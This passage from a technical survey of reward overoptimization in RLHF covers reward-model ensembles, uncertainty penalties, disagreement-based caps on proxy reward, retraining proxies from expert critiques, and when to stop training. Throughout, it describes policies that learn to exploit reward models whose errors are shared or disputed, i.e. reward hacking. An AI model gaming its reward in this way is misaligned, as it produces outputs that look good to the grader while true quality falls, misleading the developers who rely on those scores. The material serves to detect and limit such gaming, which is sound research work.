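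*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no rule based on the scores alone can solve this problem. Each score is the sum of an output's true quality and the model's error. Suppose five models all give an output a score of 2.0. Its quality may be 2.0 with no error, or 0 with an error of 2.0 in every model. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs an outside measurement, such as an expert's grade, to tell the two cases apart.

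They also show how disagreement relates to the error that remains after averaging. Let each model's error be $c+u_j$, where $c$ is shared and $u_j$ is that model's own, with all these parts independent. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the mean score. The shared part is missing from the second formula. With five models, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25, the mean score has an error variance of 1.05 and the expected disagreement is 0.2. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the error variance falls to 0.2 while the disagreement rises to 0.8. The ensemble that disagrees four times as much is about five times as accurate, measured by variance.

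Adding reward models to an ensemble helps only if their errors differ. If the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, then $J$ models are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Tests of scoring rules support using ensembles but don't favor any particular rule. Five judges scored 32 answers to each school math problem, all written by a very small language model, and the rules used those scores to select the best answer. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct candidate. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 problems, the minimum and the penalized mean each did so on 13, and the best single judge did so on 9. Across all ways of choosing the judges, panels of five selected correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges. These results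 come from selecting answers without training the policy, and a difference of one problem is too small to rank the rules.

The limit Eisenstein and colleagues found therefore still applies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also lists shared errors as a weakness of ensembles and proposes a method that needs only one reward model.

### Cheaper ensembles and single-model estimates

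Five full reward models need about five times the memory and scoring time of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduce both by sharing almost all of the network. They put three small scoring layers, or *heads*, on top of one language model and use the lowest score as the reward. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this design reached a similar gold reward to three separate models. It did so after one pass through the training data, compared with three for the separate models.

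Ensemble members that share a network should make more of the same errors, since reward models from the same pretrained copy already gave scores that were too similar in the T5 experiments. An intermediate option is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than separate linear heads did.

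The starting model may matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensembles with methods that estimate uncertainty from one model, and found that model size and initialization had the largest effects. Its results suggest that many earlier projects would have done better starting from a model already tuned for scoring. But it measures accuracy and calibration on preference data, and good results there don't guarantee that uncertainty will rise when a policy begins to exploit the reward model.

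Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested that directly. They use the vector $e$ of numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score. A matrix $M$ adds up $ee^\top$ over the model's training examples, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The uncertainty of a new output is proportional to

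$$\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}.$$

Suppose the vectors have two components and $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. An output with the vector $(1,0)$ resembles many training examples and has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with the vector $(0,1)$ resembles few and has an uncertainty of 0.5.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared this estimate with the spread of scores from three 3-billion-parameter reward models. Their estimate rose as the gap between the proxy score and the score of a 13-billion-parameter gold model widened, on both dialogue and forum summaries. On the summaries, the spread of the smaller models' scores did not rise steadily with this gap, even with five models in the ensemble.

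Zhang and colleagues then penalized uncertain outputs in two otherwise similar systems, one using a single model's uncertainty estimate and the other an ensemble's. GPT-4 and human labellers preferred the single-model policy in 64 percent of summary comparisons and the ensemble policy in 26 percent. On dialogue, the figures were 39.5 and 31 percent. The single-model policy's advantage may come partly from its larger reward model, which probably gave better scores as well as better uncertainty estimates.

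Measuring distance from the training data can flag some exploits that fool every member of an ensemble, provided the exploits also look unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues' count of unfamiliar tokens is another such measure. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar formula but measures distance from the starting policy's outputs. Such a measure would also rise when the policy improves in a new way, so the developer would sometimes lower the cap unnecessarily.

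Other single-model methods test how fragile a score is. For each output in a GRPO group, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* checks whether a small change in the reward model's weights could move the output's reward across the group's average, which would reverse the update.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales rewards down as uncertainty rises and reports 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents. That figure comes from GridWorld, a family of toy tasks in which an agent moves around a grid, so it's weak evidence about language models.

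### A cap that moves with disagreement

All the scoring rules above change the reward for particular outputs. A moving cap instead changes the limit on proxy reward as the policy changes:

$$\text{cap}=c-k\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average spread over the current policy's outputs, and $c$ and $k$ are constants that the developer estimates from true-reward checks.

Two calibrations are enough for a first estimate of $k$ and $c$. Suppose the news-summary developer measured a cap of 6.0 when the average spread was 0.4, and a cap of 5.0 later, when it was 0.9. The cap fell by 1.0 while the spread rose by 0.5, so $k=2$ and $c=6.8$. If the spread is 0.65 at some later step, the formula gives a cap of 5.5. The estimate of $k$ is rough, since its standard error is about 0.85 if each measured cap has a standard error of 0.3.

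A variance penalty does little to limit shared exploits, because it barely lowers high scores when the models agree. With $\lambda=0.5$, a summary with a mean score of 9 and a variance of 0.5 still earns 8.75, far above the cap. A moving cap does limit shared exploits, but it doesn't determine which outputs the policy gives up. The normal output and the disputed exploit both have a mean score of 1.0, so dropping either lowers the policy's average by the same amount. Only the pull towards the starting policy favors keeping the normal output.

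The developer can get both effects by applying the formula to each output, giving it a reward of $\min(\bar r,\,c-ks)$. With $c=1.5$ and $k=1$, the normal output gets 1.0 and the disputed exploit gets 0.498. The shared exploit gets 1.44 instead of 2.0, so its advantage over the normal output is smaller but remains.

Averaging over outputs makes the ensemble's spread easier to measure. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 percent, which makes any penalty on a single output noisy. Averaging over 100 outputs would reduce the relative error to about 7 percent if the errors were independent, but the real error is larger because the same five models score every output.

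Combining a moving cap with a variance penalty weakens the cap's signal. In the noisy-label experiment, the variance grew by a factor of 2.5 without a penalty, so the spread grew by about 58 percent, compared with about 10 percent with the penalty. Starting from a spread of 0.4 with $k=2$, the cap would fall by 0.46 without the penalty and 0.08 with it. The smaller fall may be appropriate if the policy has stopped exploiting the reward models, but the cap would also fall by only that much if the policy had moved to exploits they share. A value of $k$ measured without the penalty therefore doesn't carry over to a run that uses one.

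The cap can also swing up and down, because lowering it pulls the policy back, which reduces the spread and raises the cap again. If the spread rises by $m$ for each extra point of mean proxy score, and the policy reaches each new cap before the next update, every update multiplies the cap's distance from its balance point by $-km$. With $k=2$, this factor is −0.6 when $m=0.3$, so the swings die out, but −1.2 when $m=0.6$, so they grow. The developer can prevent growing swings by moving the cap only part of the way to its new value at each update.

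A cap that falls as ensemble disagreement rises doesn't seem to have experimental support yet. Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Zhang et al. all use uncertainty to change the reward itself. *RewardUQ* lists three common uses of uncertainty in policy training: penalizing uncertain outputs, filtering them out and optimizing for the worst case. None of these papers tests such a cap. A fair test would compare it with a fixed cap, using the same number of true-reward checks in both runs.

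### Why the ensemble's settings go stale

The constants $\lambda$ and $k$ and the disagreement threshold all rely on the assumption that a given spread in the ensemble's scores corresponds to a given amount of error. The developer estimates this relation from one policy's outputs, and training can change it, just as it changes the meaning of a proxy score. Penalizing disagreement makes the change more likely, because it removes exploits that the reward models score differently and leaves those that they all score too highly.

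Suppose normal outputs are worth 1 and exploits are worth 0. The developer sets a per-output cap of 1.0 when a tenth of the policy's outputs are exploits that the ensemble's reward models disagree about. Later, the policy has replaced these with an exploit that all the models reward.

| Policy | Normal | Disputed exploit | Shared exploit | Average spread | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.9 |
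| Later | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.7 |

The average spread has fallen by about 0.09 while true reward has fallen by 0.2. With $k=1$, the moving cap rises from 1.0 to 1.09. The shared exploit now receives 1.09 while the normal output still receives 1.0, so the adjustment creates a new incentive to use the exploit. A fixed cap would have kept the two rewards equal. The developer should therefore let disagreement lower the cap but raise it only during a full recalibration. She should also average the spread over several batches, because a single unusually high reading could otherwise lower the cap until the next recalibration.

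The relation between disagreement and error can change even if the policy finds no new kind of exploit. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ outputs, the limit on the average overestimate grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so it is 1.8 times as high for 100 outputs as for 4. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each model's own error has the same variance, the expected disagreement on the chosen output doesn't grow, because the average of the errors is independent of the differences between them. Real errors evidently behave differently, since disagreement rose in the PPO experiments. But under stronger optimization, the same disagreement can accompany a larger error, and a value of $k$ from early in training would then lower the cap too little.

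When new prompts or a retrained reward model call for a new cap, the developer has to measure these settings again too.

True-reward checks can reveal a stale setting if they include outputs on which the models agree. Checking only disputed outputs would miss any exploit that fools all the models. Selecting outputs by disagreement also may not be an efficient way to improve the reward models. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

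Instead, the developer can split a random sample of the current policy's outputs into low-spread and high-spread groups and have an expert grade some of each. Suppose that at calibration 5 percent of the low-spread outputs and 40 percent of the high-spread outputs failed. At the next check, an expert grades 50 low-spread outputs, which takes a little over eight hours. If six or more fail, low spread no longer predicts a failure rate near 5 percent. Six or more failures would occur about 4 percent of the time if the failure rate were still 5 percent, and about 95 percent if it had risen to 20 percent.

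The pass rate of the high-spread outputs shows whether the penalty is still useful. If these outputs now pass as often as the others, the models may be disagreeing about a new kind of good output, and the developer should reduce $\lambda$ or $k$. If the low-spread outputs fail instead, increasing $\lambda$ or $k$ would do little, because it mainly lowers the reward for outputs on which the models disagree.

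## Choosing between a new cap, a retrained proxy and stopping

Recalibrating the cap changes how much of the proxy's score counts but keeps the same proxy. This works only while the proxy still ranks better outputs above worse ones somewhere in its range. If it doesn't, a lower cap limits the damage, but training can't improve the policy under any cap, so the developer has to change the proxy or stop training.

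### Testing whether a cap can still help

The developer needs to know whether the current policy's outputs with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher true reward. She should compare outputs for the same prompt, because differences between prompts can produce a misleading correlation. For example, the proxy and the expert may both give high scores to every summary of an article that is easy to summarize. The two sets of scores would then be positively correlated across the whole sample even if the proxy ranked the summaries of each article at random.

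Ye and Benton therefore compare *advantages*. An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. As in the calculation of an average cap, a little more training should raise the true reward $R$ if the covariance between $R$ and the proxy is positive. Here the covariance is calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, which gives $\mathbb{E}[R\,A_P]$, where $A_P$ is an output's proxy advantage.

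For each candidate per-output cap $c$, she can replace the proxy score $r$ with $\min(r,c)$ and repeat the calculation. Suppose every article has one summary at each of the proxy scores 3, 5, 7 and 9. At the last calibration their average grades were 2, 6, 8 and 5, and now they are 6, 6, 5 and 3.

| Cap | Covariance at last calibration | Covariance now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
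| None | 2.8 | −2.5 |

At the last calibration, training would have improved the summaries at every cap, most of all at 7, but now it would make them worse at every cap in the table. A cap of 3 would give all four summaries the same reward, so the proxy would have no effect on training.

With an average cap, a negative covariance means the policy has passed the peak, and a lower cap may pull it back. But if the covariance is also negative among the starting policy's outputs, raising the mean score was harmful from the start.

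Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 grades to measure the correlation precisely, which would take an expert 167 hours. With 100 grades, spread over four outputs for each of 25 prompts, the standard error is about 0.12, which is small enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 most of the time, but not a correlation of 0.1.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee improvement. In some of Ye and Benton's later training rounds, the correlation was positive while the expert's scores fell. Their estimates of the change in true reward also tended to predict gains during a decline. They suggest that some problems, such as incoherent or overlong text, cause a sudden collapse that a calculation based on small changes misses. A pass therefore only justifies training until the next check, though clearly failing the test is still a good reason to give up on the proxy.

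### Updating the proxy from expert critiques

In their main experiment, Ye and Benton test what to do after a failure. They train the policy against a proxy, have the expert grade fresh outputs, and use the grades to update the proxy before training continues. In both tasks, the proxy started as the same language model as the policy, instructed to act as a grader. Training directly on the expert's scores gained 39 points out of 100 for short stories by Qwen3-8B and 18 points for research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. They report each method's result as a share of that gain.

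The less resource-intensive method is to rewrite the proxy's instructions. The expert model turned ten graded outputs into a scoring rubric. For the stories, the researchers produced 20 candidate rubrics, measured how well each one's scores correlated with the expert's on 800 graded outputs, and averaged the scores from the best three. They updated the rubrics whenever a regular check during training showed that the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation.

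Over four rounds, this recovered up to 35 percent of the possible gain in story writing with about 3,000 grades, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all the improvement came by the end of the first update. For the research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35 percent, no better than the original proxy's 39 percent. Choosing between rubrics and checking for overoptimization used most of the grades. Showing the proxy a few complete examples of expert grading was largely ineffective, but using separate examples for each story prompt did about as well as rubrics, with about 5,000 grades.

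The more resource-intensive method, *full-trace distillation*, fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, the score and the reasoning about the score.

| Task and setting | Initial grades | Grades per update | Steps between updates | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
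| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Even with the lightest setting, three updates would bring the total to 7,500 grades, or about seven months of full-time work for a human expert. Using much less data can make a proxy worse. The story proxy agreed with the expert less after it was fine-tuned on a small number of grades. A developer with 100 grades should use them to set a cap or write a rubric.

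Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's numerical score, using as many grades as the heavy setting. The policy overoptimized this scalar-only proxy within 200 steps of every update, while the fully distilled proxy stayed useful through intervals of 800 steps. Each update sharply raised the scalar-only proxy's correlation with the expert on the current policy's outputs, but both the correlation and the expert's scores fell again within a few hundred steps.

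The scalar result is relevant to caps because conventional reward models also output a single number. It comes from one task, with one or two runs per method and no KL penalty, so 200 steps is not a general limit. But it shows that a high correlation right after retraining is a poor guide to how long the proxy will last.

The written critique seems to provide most of the useful information. In another version, the researchers gave the proxy the expert's feedback during grading, then trained it to give the same assessment without it. This recovered about 80 percent of the gain in story writing, whether or not the feedback included the expert's score. An expert could therefore write critiques for retraining and score only the outputs the developer needs to set the cap.

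### Several rounds of retraining

Developers have retrained reward models on newer outputs for years. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed the approach partly because early preference data contained few high-scoring responses. Newer policies produced more of them, which should help the reward model tell good responses from very good ones.

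*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Nearly every version of the experiment used eight random seeds.

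Overoptimization weakened over the rounds, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at large distances when each round restarted from the original policy. Most versions improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

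Training each reward model on the data from every round so far worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Newer data also helped by itself. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first one. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest.

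The starting policy had a large effect. Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable, but it discarded the previous round's progress. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights produced steady gains on average but did not fix the most badly overoptimized runs.

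Ye and Benton continued from the latest policy and still recovered the full gain in their heavy settings. This probably worked because they usually updated the distilled proxies before serious damage occurred, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps even if gold scores had collapsed. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so a developer who catches the decline late should return to an earlier checkpoint before using a new proxy.

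Restarting can work well if the proxy was trained on later outputs. When Ye and Benton trained a fresh policy, the distilled proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy did not. All three had similar correlations with the expert near the starting policy. The later two agreed with the expert more closely than the first only after several hundred training steps, so a test on the starting policy's outputs would not have identified them as better.

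### Retraining without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model without collecting new labels. The method reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. In a test on forum summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model rated the policy's summary above a reference in 62.9 percent of cases after ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent after three rounds of the new method.

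Much of the benefit may come from moving the reference for the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. The researchers moved the reference to the latest policy each time they changed the reward model. In a comparison with one seed, moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. The weights were all close to 1, because the researchers raised the probability ratios to the power of 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. A ratio of one million becomes a weight of about 1.014.

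The method needs the original policy's probability for every labelled response. It also misses the same cases as reweighted grades, so a developer who has just found a new exploit still needs fresh examples of it.

### Why a retrained proxy needs a new cap

A retrained proxy may score on a different scale. If the new model gives every summary half its old score plus 1, the equivalent of the old cap of 6 is 4. A cap left at 6 would never take effect, because 6 is now the highest possible score. Wolf and colleagues remove such differences by rescaling all scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before comparing reward models.

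She could convert the cap from 6 to 4 by scoring the same summaries with both models. The 4 is only a first guess, because retraining also changes the proxy's errors. The old model may have overrated long summaries that scored above 6. The new one may judge length correctly but overrate summaries full of invented dates that score 3 or more, which she couldn't learn from the old cap.

She therefore has to use expert grades to measure the new cap and any other setting that depends on the proxy's errors, such as the penalty for ensemble disagreement or the recalibration interval. Rescoring graded summaries with the new proxy takes little compute, but she should leave out those she used for retraining, because the proxy will look too accurate on them. Setting aside a random fifth of each batch of grades before retraining leaves her with summaries she can use.

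A cap on a relative measure, such as a win rate, avoids the problem of scale, because adding a constant to every score or doubling them all would not change it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model for social apps, developed with reward models that the team updated along the way. Before release, the team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. It then ran seven-day tests with real users to measure engagement, which it wanted to increase.

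The twelfth version had a reward-model win rate of 70.7 percent on prompts from users, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. Its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7 percent. In the user test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9 percent. The team then capped the win rate at 65 percent, with 60 percent as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

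The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This is useful evidence from a real product. However, the limit is based largely on one failure, and the team did not release a later version above it for comparison. Engagement may also be a poor measure of what is good for users.

### Stopping or going back

Stopping needs no new proxy and no further training, but the developer gives up any later improvement. The earlier tests of a pessimistic stopping rule, run in small simulated environments, showed that this loss can be large. In a wider set of 30,400 tests in such environments, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent. A developer who always stops early would therefore often give up gains without preventing a fall in true reward.

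Evidence of a decline makes stopping more attractive. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard reward model, GPT-4 gave early stopping a higher win rate than training with a KL penalty.

The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint if she saved several. There is no reason to keep a checkpoint whose true reward is below that of the base policy, the model that training started from. *Correlated Proxies* counts such a policy as reward hacking.

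Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average grade biases that average slightly upward. If eight checkpoints are equally good and each has 100 grades, the highest average will exceed the true value by about 0.14 standard deviations through luck. She should grade a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint before relying on its average.

### What each choice costs

The label counts below come from experiments with small models or model graders, so they are only starting points. The times assume ten minutes per grade.

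| Choice | Expert labels | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cap | 100 to 200 grades (17 to 33 hours) | Very little | The proxy no longer ranks outputs correctly |
| New rubric | About 750 grades per round (125 hours) | Grading with several candidate rubrics | Little gain after the first update |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques | 3,000 grades, then 1,500 per update (500 and 250 hours) | Fine-tuning and further policy training | New errors, especially with too few grades |
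| Reward model retrained on comparisons | About 1,000 comparisons per round | Reward-model training and further policy training | Rapid overoptimization of the new model |
| Stop or go back | About 100 grades to confirm the checkpoint (17 hours) | None | Lost improvement |

Retraining takes more compute if the policy restarts from the beginning. In Wolf and colleagues' small experiment, four complete rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU. With larger models, repeating the policy training could take far more compute than updating the proxy.

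### A decision procedure

1. **Check for a decline.** Grade four outputs from the current policy for each of 25 random prompts, and compare them with the last good checkpoint on the same prompts. If the average has fallen by 0.3 standard deviations or more, return to that checkpoint and use its grades in the next step.

2. **Test the proxy.** For each candidate cap, calculate the correlation between capped proxy scores and expert grades within prompts. If the best correlation is above 0.2, set the cap there, train for 50 steps and check again. Two such checks in a row that end in a decline count as a failure, even if the correlation is still positive.

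3. **Resolve unclear results.** A correlation between 0 and 0.2 could be luck. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 600 grades, or 100 hours. If that is too expensive, treat the result as a failure.

4. **Choose an update that the budget allows.** With fewer than about 750 grades, stop. With more, rewrite the rubric once if the proxy is a language model that follows written instructions. With at least 4,500, fine-tune it on expert critiques, which pays for the initial training and one update. For a conventional reward model, collect about 1,000 new comparisons and train on them together with the old ones.

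5. **Calibrate the new proxy.** Repeat the test in step 2 with grades that played no part in retraining, including some from a copy of the policy trained further against the new proxy. If it passes, set a new cap and resume from the last good checkpoint. If no checkpoint beats the starting policy, restart from there.

6. **Limit the number of rounds.** Stop when a round of retraining brings no measurable gain in expert grades. After three rounds, continue only if the third brought a clear improvement.

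The developer in the summary example found a negative covariance at every cap. If she can get only 400 more grades, she should return to the last good checkpoint, use 100 of them to confirm its quality and stop training. With 5,000, she could switch to a language-model grader, fine-tune it on critiques and resume from the same checkpoint, with about 500 grades left for the new cap and later checks.
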